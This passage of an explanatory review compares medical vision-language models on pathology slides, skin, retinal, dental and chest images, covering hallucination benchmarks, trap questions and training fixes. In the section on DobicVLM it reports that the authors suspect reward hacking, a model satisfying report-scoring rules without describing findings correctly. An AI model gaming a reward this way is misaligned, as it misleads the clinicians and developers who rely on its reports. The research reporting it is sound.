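In the radiology studies, a good closed specialised model usually wrote better reports than a chatbot, while open medical models were often no better than chatbots, or worse. The pathology studies show a similar pattern. There is less evidence on skin, eye and dental images, and much of it concerns diagnoses and disease grades rather than written descriptions.

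### Why someone has to choose parts of a slide

A pathologist looks at the general layout of the tissue on a slide, then zooms in on suspicious cells. Laboratories now scan slides into whole-slide images, which can exceed a billion pixels. When Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5 in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026), it accepted at most 50 images per request and shrank any image larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Fifty images of that size contain about 52 million pixels, or 5% of a billion-pixel slide. Shrinking the whole slide to fit would keep the layout but lose the detail of the cells, so a person or a program has to choose which regions the model sees and at what magnification.

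Researchers testing chatbots had often cut small squares at random from pathology images, each 224 pixels wide at 20× magnification, or about a tenth of a millimetre across. They asked the chatbot about each square separately and took the most common answer. Weihrauch and colleagues instead showed GPT-5 a set of 20 larger squares together, each 896 pixels wide at 10×, so that each covered 64 times as much tissue. GPT-5's accuracy at naming the type of cancer rose from 15.1% to 39.5%, and at naming the organ from 38.1% to 62.9%.

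The model was the same in both cases, so earlier papers that used the small squares had overstated how far chatbots were behind specialised models. But no single setting suits every task. Grading prostate cancer worked better at higher magnification, probably because the grade depends on finer detail.

### A specialised assistant and two chatbots

The best direct comparison, *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by having pathologists choose the regions. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+ on 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. PathChat+ is a closed pathology assistant whose developers work at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each question, the models received a low-resolution overview and up to four close-ups.

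| | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours recognised as tumours (of 232) | 227 | 229 | 176 |
| Other conditions wrongly called tumours (of 68) | 10 | 34 | 9 |
| Score for naming the organ (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Similarity of the diagnosis to the right answer (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The counts in the first two rows come from the published percentages. Gemini found nearly every tumour but also called half of the other conditions tumours, while GPT-5 missed 56 tumours. When asked how a tumour would behave, GPT-5 called about a third of the malignant ones benign. PathChat+ made far fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it never used the categories "in situ" (abnormal cells that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) or "uncertain", so it was wrong about all ten lesions that belonged in them.

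Pathologists also read 115 of the cases. On these, PathChat+ scored 0.86 for its diagnoses, against 0.88 for experts in the relevant field and 0.79 for non-experts, some of whom were still in training. These are automatic similarity scores, so a wrong disease with a similar name can earn partial credit.

PathChat+'s lead also depended on the type of question. It was better at recognising and naming what was on the slide. On multiple-choice questions, all three models got between 74% and 78% right, with no significant difference between them. On open questions written for each case, Gemini beat PathChat+ on seven of the eight text measures.

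PathChat+'s developers ran the model on the test themselves, although the organisers keep the reference answers private. The test also included only cases that a pathologist could diagnose from ordinary stained slides, without genetic or other extra tests. More importantly, a hospital using these models in the same way would still need a pathologist to find the relevant regions first.

### When the model has to search the slide

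*Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation* (Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram, 2026) tested two general-purpose agents, ChatGPT 5.0 in agent mode and Surfer, from the company H. The agents operated an online slide viewer, described what they found and proposed a diagnosis. The 35 cases were tumours and similar growths from animals, mostly dogs. A veterinary pathologist marked the answers, and a second pathologist did the same task as the agents.

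| What the reader received | ChatGPT: correct diagnoses | Surfer: correct diagnoses | Pathologist: correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide only | 2 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| Slide, organ and details of the animal | 10 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| A pathologist's written description, no slide | 24 of 35 | 24 of 35 | not tested |

Both agents did far better when given a pathologist's description of the slide instead of the slide itself. They evidently had a good deal of information about tumours but could not extract the necessary facts from the image. They could operate the viewer but often did not navigate to the most relevant parts of the slide.

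This study also graded each description on 13 features, such as the shape of the growth, how clearly its edge stood out and what the cell nuclei looked like. ChatGPT got 336 of 455 features wrong when given only the slide, and 270 wrong when also given the organ and the animal. The slides were the same, so some of the improvement probably came from guessing. ChatGPT tended to name a tumour common in that species and organ, and a description of a typical tumour will sometimes match the real one. Neither agent ever declined to answer.

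The cases were textbook examples from a teaching collection, so they should have been easier than ordinary ones, but animal tissue is probably rarer than human tissue in a chatbot's training data.

A simpler way of searching works better. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) built GIANT, a program that shows a chatbot an overview of the slide and lets it request close-ups one at a time. GPT-5 with GIANT named the right cancer type, out of 30, for 32.3% of slides. None of the six publicly available pathology chat systems they tested exceeded 9.3%. Buckley and colleagues did not test PathChat, whose code is not public. On questions written by pathologists, GPT-5 with GIANT scored 57.0% and the other systems scored at most 48.4%. SlideChat, an open pathology model, scored higher than GPT-5 with GIANT on one set of questions,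 but those came from the same process that had produced SlideChat's training data.

Specialised training can still work here. TITAN, a pathology model that classifies slides but does not chat, got 88.8% of the cancer types right. The slides therefore contained enough information for the task, but the chat models failed to extract it.

A pathologist also read 28 of GPT-5's reasoning records from harder, open-ended cases. The model repeatedly described adnexal structures (hair follicles and glands, in skin) that were not there. It also called ordinary tissue edges "margins", the term for the edges of a surgical cut, which pathologists check for remaining cancer. Someone reading only the text could take that word as evidence about whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour.

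### Why open pathology models do badly

Newer chatbots still outperform open pathology models. In *PathoArgus*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) asked models four-option questions about whole slides, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 scored 57.1%, compared with 36.7% for Lingshu, an open general medical model, and 30.5% for WSI-LLaVA, the best open pathology model.

Some of the failures probably have more to do with the form of a model's answers than with its ability to read tissue. In *EviPathBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 63.5% of small tissue patches, while two open pathology models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. One of them, Quilt-LLaVA, scored about 7%, which is low enough to suggest that it was not answering in the required form. Buckley and colleagues had the same problem with Quilt-LLaVA and needed another model to extract its answers.

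Pathology training can also teach a model to answer from the question alone. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Patho-R1, an open pathology model, with the general-purpose model it was built from. On one set of questions, pathology training raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with the image and by 17.3 points without it. Patho-R1 had gained pathology knowledge, but the image improved its accuracy less than it improved the original model's.

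GPT-5.6's answers did not reliably depend on the tissue shown either. In one part of their test, Liu and colleagues gave it three sets of slides and asked which set, if any, contained the relevant tissue. They asked each question four times, with the relevant slides in the first, second or third set, or missing. GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time, but it got all four versions right for only 19 of 483 questions. If its correct answers had been scattered at random, it would have got all four right for about 51 questions, so it probably kept failing on the same one or two versions.

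Models built to write pathology reports also make errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between such models that used about 10,500 slides from five hospitals. The entries tended to give a more specific diagnosis than was justified. They were also unreliable on quantities, a problem the organisers call "numeric hallucination". Prostate reports, for example, include a Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks and helps decide the treatment. A wrong score is hard to spot because it looks just like a right one. These errors occurred even though the organisers had removed the borderline cases.

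### Skin photographs

In Google's four-option test on skin images, the chatbot Gemini 3 Pro chose the right condition in 84% of cases, more often than MedGemma 1.5. Part of the gap may come from details that MedGemma's encoder detects but its text leaves out.

However, a score for choosing among four diagnoses does not measure how well a model describes a lesion. A useful description of a mole gives its colour, whether its border is regular, and whether it is flat or raised. A model could correctly choose "melanoma" and still describe an irregular border as smooth. If a doctor used that description to decide how urgently to see the patient, the correct diagnosis might not prevent harm.

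An average score can also hide differences between skin tones. If nine in ten test photographs show light skin, a model that is right on 87% of those and 57% of the others would average 84%. Such a gap is plausible because redness is often harder to see on dark skin, but only separate scores for each skin tone would show whether it exists. Neither model's score is therefore enough to judge how well that model would describe a lesion on a particular patient.

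### Retinal photographs

But in Google's test on photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, the specialised MedGemma 1.5 graded diabetic eye disease more accurately than the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. Specialised training may suit this kind of grading because the categories are fixed and large collections of graded photographs already exist.

*HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) describes a newer research system that also tries to control what a vision-language model writes. The system connects the model to a database of 156,294 relationships between eye conditions, signs and treatments. It drafts five answers, scores how well each matches both the image and the database, and keeps the best. It had a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 92.1% for diabetic eye disease.

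Wu and colleagues also report 42.2% fewer hallucinations than existing medical models, but this figure is less convincing. They counted a claim as a hallucination only if it neither matched the image nor had support in the database. A claim of bleeding in a healthy retina could go uncounted if the database linked bleeding to the patient's disease. The system also uses similar checks to choose its answers, so it partly selects answers that will score well on this measure. The comparison included open medical models and Qwen-VL-Chat, an older general-purpose model, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

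The results from 512 patients are more informative because the researchers counted errors by their likely consequences. They defined a serious hallucination as an unsupported statement that could delay a referral or lead to unnecessary urgent treatment. This includes missing sight-threatening disease, which most other studies would count as an omission. Such errors appeared in 8.5% of responses. The study used existing records, so it did not test whether patients did better with the system.

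### A dental test in which the flags meant nothing

Dentists use periapical X-rays, which show a whole tooth and the bone around its root, to look for disease at the root tip. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 256 of these X-rays from four private clinics. Three specialist radiologists had judged half of them diseased and half healthy.

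ChatGPT-5 flagged 112 of the 128 diseased dental films, a sensitivity of 87.5%. It also flagged 112 of the 128 healthy ones, so its specificity was 12.5%. It therefore distinguished diseased films from healthy ones no better than chance. Half of the films it flagged were diseased (112 of 224), as were half of those it called normal (16 of 32).

The same is true however common the disease is. The table applies ChatGPT-5's dental rates and HalluciGuard-Eye's retinal rates to a hypothetical group of 800 patients, 80 of whom have the disease.

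| | ChatGPT-5, teeth | HalluciGuard-Eye, retinas |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged (of 80) | 70 | 72 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 720) | 630 | 57 |
| Chance of disease before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of disease after a flag | 10% | 56% |
| Chance of disease after no flag | 10% | 1% |

The two systems have nearly the same sensitivity, but ChatGPT-5, unlike the other system, did not flag diseased teeth detectably more often than healthy ones, so its results give the clinician no useful information. With 128 films in each group, its true flagging rates could differ by about eight percentage points. It may therefore have had a slight ability that the study could not detect, but one too small to be of much use.

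In the study by Hassanein and colleagues, half the patients whose films ChatGPT-5 called normal had disease. A dentist who spent less time on those films would be neglecting diseased patients. The figures therefore do not support the researchers' suggestion that ChatGPT-5 could work as a first screen, which they based partly on how few lesions it missed.

The prompt may have encouraged false findings. It asked for the lesion's border and shape, with no option for a film without a lesion. The chatbot could still call a film normal, but most of the form applied only to films with a lesion.

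ChatGPT-5 agreed with the radiologists on whether an image showed the upper or lower jaw in 92.9% of cases, but on the lesion's border in only 52.7%. It described a sharp border with a dense rim, as in a textbook example, more often than they did. These results need some caution because the paper's tables contain a contradiction. Healthy films were supposed to show an intact lamina dura, the thin layer of bone lining the tooth socket, but the tables list the radiologists as finding it lost in 254 of the 256 films.

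The study did not include a specialised model. Hassanein and colleagues cite sensitivities of 92% to 98% for software trained to detect these lesions, but ChatGPT-5's result shows that sensitivity means little without specificity.

### The image type and the age of the model

GPT-5 made opposite mistakes on pathology slides and dental films. In the DALPHIN test it missed about a quarter of the tumours and raised few false alarms, while on dental films it flagged nearly everything. The type of image may explain part of the difference, but the prompts differed too. Lems and colleagues included a reminder in their prompt that a lesion might not be a tumour, because without it the models had focused on tumours in earlier trials. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a chatbot that raises few false alarms on one kind of image will do the same on another.

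Newer general-purpose models did better than older ones on the same images. With GIANT, GPT-4o named the right cancer type for 8.5% of slides and GPT-5 for 32.3%. In *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a smaller improvement on 459 textbook cases of mouth and jaw disease, from 18.7% for GPT-4o to 31.6% for o3.

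Newer chatbots have probably also reduced PathChat's lead on multiple-choice questions. In 2024, the original PathChat got 90.5% of multiple-choice diagnoses right when it also had clinical details, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4V, according to *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology*. In DALPHIN, PathChat+ had no clear lead over GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple choice. The two tests used different questions, so the change cannot be measured exactly.

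Newer models still have trouble with simple questions about tissue. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, six chatbot models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to say whether breast tissue was benign or malignant. They averaged 69.4%, compared with the 55.2% they would have scored by always answering "benign". When they were given only an outline of the cell nuclei, their average fell to 49.6%, but they remained fairly confident.

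Choosing regions is hard because the slides are so large, and a newer model does not remove that difficulty. Changing how GPT-5 received the slides improved its accuracy on cancer types by 24 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 did in GIANT. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with a much smaller model trained on their own questions. Its score rose from 32.4% to 50.4%, within seven points of GPT-5.6, when a program chose regions that were relevant to the question and spread across the slides.

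## Tests designed to provoke false descriptions

ChatGPT-5 called most healthy dental films diseased when its prompt asked for the border and shape of a lesion. Hassanein and colleagues probably did not intend that prompt to mislead the model, but other researchers mislead models deliberately. They ask about a finding that is absent, or supply the wrong image, and count how often the model answers as if there were no mistake. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this. It matters because patients sometimes upload the wrong picture and doctors sometimes ask questions based on a wrong assumption.

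### Four kinds of trap

These invented examples show the main kinds.

| Trap | Image | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent finding | Chest X-ray with no fluid around the lungs | How large is the left pleural effusion? | There is no effusion |
| Wrong image | Photograph of a retina | Which lung shows pneumonia? | The image does not show the lungs |
| Only false options | Chest X-ray whose one abnormality is a pneumothorax | Does it show a broken rib, a nodule, an enlarged heart or none of the above? | None of the above |
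| False suggestion | Normal chest X-ray | A colleague says this is pneumonia. Is that right, and why? | No, the lungs are clear |

Many of these tests are multiple-choice, with one option that lets the model object to the question. Researchers also ask similar questions without a trap, because a model that objected to every question would avoid every trap without being useful.

### MedVH

In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose and five medical models on all four traps, using questions about chest X-rays. They concluded that medical models do better on standard tasks but hallucinate more. In this study, hallucinating means accepting a false premise or reporting disease that the image does not show. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

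| Task | GPT-4V | LLaVA (general, open) | LLaVA-Med (medical, open) | CheXagent (chest X-ray, open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong image | 97.8 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Same task, right image | 24.4 | 34.4 | 21.6 | 41.0 |
| Only false options | 24.4 | 47.8 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Same task, right option included | 26.2 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 45.8 |
| Absent finding | 35.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 18.2 |
| Same task, sound question | 18.6 | 36.6 | 16.8 | 54.0 |

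The conclusion fits CheXagent and GPT-4V fairly well. CheXagent answered many more ordinary questions correctly than GPT-4V, but it rarely detected a wrong image and was half as likely to reject a question about an absent finding. The conclusion fits the other models poorly. LLaVA-Med shows no such trade-off, because it did worse than both general-purpose models in the table on every ordinary task. LLaVA, which has no medical training, detected fewer wrong images than any of the medical models given this test.

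GPT-4V's score of 97.8% is also weak evidence of medical knowledge because, as Gu and colleagues point out, telling a retina from a chest takes hardly any. CheXagent did slightly better than GPT-4V at rejecting a list of false diagnoses.

The wording of the options affects these scores too. LLaVA scored 47.8% largely because it tended to choose "None of the above". In the other two tasks, the option for rejecting the question was a sentence such as "This is not a suitable question for the image". When the researchers replaced it with "None of the above", LLaVA's score rose sharply and GPT-4V's fell.

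The false-suggestion task exposed a different fault, which was disagreeing too readily. CheXagent rejected 96.4% of the wrong answers that the researchers suggested, but it also rejected 76.8% of the right ones. LLaVA-Med rejected right answers (54.0%) more often than wrong ones (30.8%). A test that offered only wrong suggestions would make this tendency look like a strength.

When asked to write a report, with no trap, CheXagent did better than GPT-4V. Of the diseases CheXagent mentioned, 46.1% were absent, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4V.

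### Five types of image

MedVH covers only chest X-rays, and the models tested on it are old. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) presents a test with 1,000 questions on CT, MRI, chest X-rays, pathology images and ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). A quarter of the questions are ordinary and the rest contain a trap. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for eight of the ten models tested, with the number of parameters in billions (B).

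| Model | Ordinary | Wrong type of image | Absent finding or other false premise | False suggestion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B (general, open) | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 99.2 | 83.2 | 34.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (general, open) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (general, open) | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
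| Qwen2-VL 7B (general, open) | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Cao and Peng compared general-purpose and medical models of equal size. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 64.2% and MedGemma 4B 27.0%, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.3% and LLaVA-Med 7.5%. In both pairs, the general-purpose model scored higher on all five types of image.

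Nearly every model did worst on false suggestions. Even Qwen3-VL 8B, which recognised almost every wrong type of image, resisted only 38.0% of them. Asking a model to confirm a suspicion is therefore the way of asking most likely to give a doctor false confirmation.

The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the top four models, which include MedGemma 27B. Its test uses only the models' rankings on 20 combinations of image and question type, not the size of the gaps between them. On the same 1,000 questions, a 16-point gap between Qwen3-VL 8B and MedGemma 27B is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

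### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

Medical fine-tuning may not be the reason the medical models in both studies were easier to mislead. Cao and Peng write of "an illusion of progress" from fine-tuning on medical data, but the models in their pairs match in size and differ in origin. Google built MedGemma from its own Gemma 3, while Qwen3-VL comes from Alibaba. LLaVA-Med belongs to the same family as LLaVA-1.5 but is not a fine-tuned copy of it.

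Two other results in the table also count against the explanation. MedGemma 4B handled only 2.4% of the false premises correctly, but MedGemma 27B handled 70.0%, so medical training does not by itself remove the ability to reject them. Qwen2-VL 7B, which has no special medical training, handled only 20.0% correctly, while its smaller successor, Qwen3-VL 4B, reached 74.8%. The quality of the underlying general model evidently matters a great deal.

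A fair test compares a medical model with the model it was built from. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma with Gemma 3. The study turned 1,089 published case reports, with 3,760 images, into conversations that gave the model the history, test results and images a little at a time. Software then split the model's reasoning into individual claims and compared them with the reasoning in the case report. The hallucination score is the share of the model's claims that the report's reasoning does not support. The overall figures given here are averages across specialties, weighted by the number of cases in each.

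| Model | Unsupported facts, all cases, % | Unsupported facts, radiology cases, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.7 | 26.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 14.3 | 16.6 |

Medical training lowered the hallucination score by 6.4 points for the small model and 2.0 for the large one. The share of reference facts the models recovered hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from leaving more out. *MedGemma Technical Report* also reports that MedGemma outperforms Gemma 3 of the same size on standard medical image tasks.

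The Qwen rows help to explain Cao and Peng's result. Medical training clearly helped MedGemma 4B in this test, but the model still produced more unsupported facts than Qwen3-VL 4B. MedGemma is built on Gemma 3, which was weaker than Qwen3-VL to begin with, and the medical training did not make up the difference.

However, these conversations contained nothing designed to mislead the models, and many of the facts came from the written history rather than the images. MedGemma could reason more accurately than Gemma 3 and still be easier to mislead. Running Gemma 3 on Cao and Peng's 1,000 questions would show whether it is, and would cost little because the model is free to download.

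Fine-tuning can do harm. Patho-R1, the pathology model, gained less from the image than the general-purpose model it was built from. The effect seems to depend on the training. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) found that LLaVA-Med hallucinated more than general-purpose models in open-ended answers, while MedQwen, a medical model that the paper introduces, hallucinated less than both groups. That is a developer's result for its own model, but it is evidence against the idea that medical training is always harmful.

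### Where the figures of 76.6% and 51.3% come from

Two medians recur in arguments against specialised models: general-purpose models gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and medical models 51.3%. The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, June 2026) uses them as evidence about models for CT, MRI and other scans, although the tests that produced them contained no images.

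The numbers come from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones. It defines a medical hallucination as output that is wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. The models answered questions from Med-HALT, a collection of written tests. Three of its seven tasks test reasoning, such as recognising that a medical question is nonsense. The other four test recall of details from published papers, such as the title for a given PubMed number. Gu and colleagues list Med-HALT as a test without images in their comparison.

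The gap is large. The paper's statistics imply that a general-purpose model beat a medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. But the medical models included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare, small text-only models built from early versions of Meta's LLaMA, while the general-purpose models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in age and size could account for much of the gap. MedGemma, which can read images, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, but it too was answering written questions in this test.

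Alshahrani and Behzad concede that Med-HALT is "weighted toward language-mediated reasoning tasks", but this understates the problem. They also misstate another figure from the same paper. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, but their abstract reports a reduction of up to 86.4%. A method could help in that many comparisons while reducing hallucinations only slightly in each.

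Reasoning does not reliably help with images either. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL with versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions scored 1.8 to 3.4 points higher for hallucination at all three model sizes.

### How training reports teach false statements

Radiologists write reports for colleagues and include information that isn't in the image. They compare the image with last year's film, give a nodule's size from the scanner's own scale, and record that they telephoned the result to the ward. A developer who trains a model on the report and a single image is therefore training it to produce such statements from that image alone.

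The training method then makes the model reproduce them. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a penalty on each word of the real report:

penalty = −log P(next word | image, words so far)

Suppose that 75 of every 100 training reports contain a comparison and that nothing in the image reveals which ones. If the model gives a comparison the probability p, its average penalty for that choice is:

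−0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the average penalty is lowest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.56. For a model that almost never made comparisons, with p = 0.01, it would be 3.46. Training therefore pushes the model towards inventing comparisons about as often as radiologists make real ones, and MAIRA-2 did roughly that when it had no earlier films. The same arithmetic applies to measurements and telephone calls.

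It also applies to any abnormality that the encoder did not capture. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as overfitting to boilerplate, in which the model learns the stock phrases of the hospitals in its training data and does worse elsewhere.

### Changing the training data

The direct remedy is to make the training reports match what the model receives. A developer can delete comparisons, measurements and mentions of telephone calls from the reports, or can supply the earlier films and scale on which the comparisons and measurements depend. Deletion is simpler, but it leaves the model with no examples of how to describe change when an earlier film is available. Supplying the missing films worked for MAIRA-2, which then made far fewer baseless comparisons and mentions of side views.

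Another option is to train models on examples that teach them to resist traps. *MedHallTune* (2025) provides more than 100,000 images and a million pairs of instructions and answers for such training. Models trained on it improved, including on sets of medical questions from other sources. The gain may be smaller for kinds of trap missing from the training examples.

Some methods improve results without retraining. Most models in MedVH did better on false suggestions when the prompt included a warning that the suggested answer might be wrong. Gu and colleagues also had a general-purpose model break a doubtful question into simpler ones, put these to CheXagent or another chest X-ray model, and combine the answers. The pair did better than the best single model, which makes sense because CheXagent and GPT-4V had each done better on different tasks.

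### Rewarding correct reports

Reinforcement learning replaces the word-by-word penalty with a score for the whole report. Liu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, started from the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B and fine-tuned it on chest X-ray reports. In the next stage, the model wrote 16 reports for each X-ray and software scored them against the radiologist's. Training then made the better reports more likely and the worse ones less likely:

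advantage of a report = (its score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

At first the score combined the overlap in findings with similarity of meaning. The developers later added a clinical reward of 1/(errors + 1), using a language model to count the errors. A report with no errors gets a reward of 1, and a report with one error gets half that. The number of clinical errors fell steadily during training with this reward, but stopped falling in a trial without it.

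Four radiologists then graded reports from the finished model, UniRG-CXR, and three others.

| Model | Clinically significant false findings, average | Clinically significant omissions, average | All errors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR (specialised, open) | 0.292 | 0.875 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.492 | 0.975 | 2.58 |
| MedVersa (specialised, open) | 0.433 | 1.183 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma (specialised, open) | 0.533 | 1.283 | 3.33 |

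UniRG-CXR reported 41% fewer significant false findings than GPT-5, though the two models made nearly the same number of errors in total. Omissions remained three times as common as false findings. The test X-rays came from a collection that also supplied some of UniRG-CXR's training reports, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the models differ in many other ways.

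The choice of reward matters. In *DobicVLM*, Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler one. They fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on about 1,000 reports, then rewarded it for using the right headings, naming the expected parts of the body, keeping to a sensible length and matching the wording of the radiologist's conclusion. Four doctors graded the results blind on 69 cases. They judged the level of invented findings acceptable in 65.1% of gradings for the new model, 68.8% for the original MedGemma and 41.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

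The difference between the two versions of MedGemma is small for a test of 69 cases, but there was little reason to expect an improvement, because the scoring rules give a report credit for mentioning the heart whether or not it describes the heart correctly. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without doing what the rule was meant to encourage.

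A third system, KERM, combines rewards with retrieval. For each X-ray, it searches 100,000 sentences from earlier reports and passes the five most relevant to the model. Zhao, Xia and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, report that KERM raised the F1 score for findings on MIMIC-CXR from an earlier model's 0.371 to 0.415. F1 combines recall, the share of real findings that the model reports, with precision, the share of its reported findings that are real.

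| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (KM) | 0.458 | 0.348 | 0.371 |
| KERM | 0.394 | 0.436 | 0.415 |

KERM improves only on recall, omitting fewer findings than the earlier model. Its precision is lower, so despite the paper's title, a larger share of what it reports is false. About 61% of the findings it reported were absent from the reference, compared with 54% for the earlier model.

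### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding works during text generation and needs no new training. The software computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the real image and once with a blurred or blank one. It then favours words that the real image makes more likely.

In the invented case of the 70-year-old with breathlessness, fluid around the lung and a heart of normal size, the model has written "The heart is" and must choose the next word.

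| Next word | Probability with the X-ray | Probability with a blank image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| enlarged | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| normal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "enlarged". The comparison shows that the text about the patient gives this word its high probability and that the X-ray lowers it, so contrastive decoding chooses "normal". In practice, the software chooses only among words that are already fairly probable, because a very unlikely word can have a high ratio by chance.

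The method cannot recover a detail that the encoder missed, because the image would not make the word for that detail any more likely. Mall and colleagues do not show how much their version helps Harrison.Rad 1.5.

### Trick-or-Treat

The latest chatbots also invent findings, and adding a second image can be enough to make them do so. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) paired real chest X-rays with AI-generated photographs of patients, using two photographs of the same person for each of 40 conditions. One showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox when the X-ray showed a lung infection. The other showed something that looked similar but was unrelated, such as acne. Doctors checked the images.

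Three models described each photograph alone and then together with the X-ray. Their instructions were to describe only what was visible in the photograph. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each description contained a clinically significant abnormality that was not there.

| Model | Unrelated photograph alone, % with a false finding | With the X-ray, % | Related photograph alone, % with a false finding | With the X-ray, % |
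|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Adding an X-ray to an unrelated photograph made false findings more common. The increase was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon. The invented findings tended to support the disease that the X-ray suggested. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when it had only the photograph. After seeing an X-ray with fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, a sign of a rare syndrome that also causes such fluid. Claude Fable 5.1 described a patient's spots as all at a similar stage, which fits acne, but after seeing an X-ray it described them as at different stages, which fits chickenpox.

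These errors are particularly hard to catch because the two descriptions support each other. A reader who sees fluid around the lungs and abnormal nails in the same report seems to have two independent pieces of evidence for the diagnosis, but the model derived one finding from the other.

The rates do not show how often this would happen in a clinic. Banerjee and colleagues chose unrelated findings that resembled signs of disease, and used only 40 pairs of each kind. Doctors might also misread nail polish after seeing a suspicious X-ray, but none took the test. The study included no specialised models, so it cannot show whether they would do better.

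Keeping the images apart would prevent some of these errors and cause others, because a related X-ray helped the models. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the share of related photographs with any significant error, whether a false finding or an omission, from 15.0% to 2.5%. For unrelated photographs, it raised that share from 40.0% to 57.5%. If a fraction m of a clinic's pairs are related, adding the X-ray reduces errors overall only when:

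2.5m + 57.5(1 − m) < 15m + 40(1 − m)

This holds when m, the share of pairs with a common cause, is above about 0.58. At these rates, a clinic with a lower share would get fewer errors by having the model describe each photograph before it received the X-ray.

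## Experiments that take the image away

Adding a chest X-ray changed what GPT-6 Astra reported in a photograph of someone's nails. Other researchers ask chatbots about an image without supplying one. The chatbot should say that the image is missing, but *Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), found that chatbots usually describe it instead. The paper uses the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model describes an image that nobody supplied, without expressing doubt or mentioning that anything is missing.

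### Two hundred questions and no pictures

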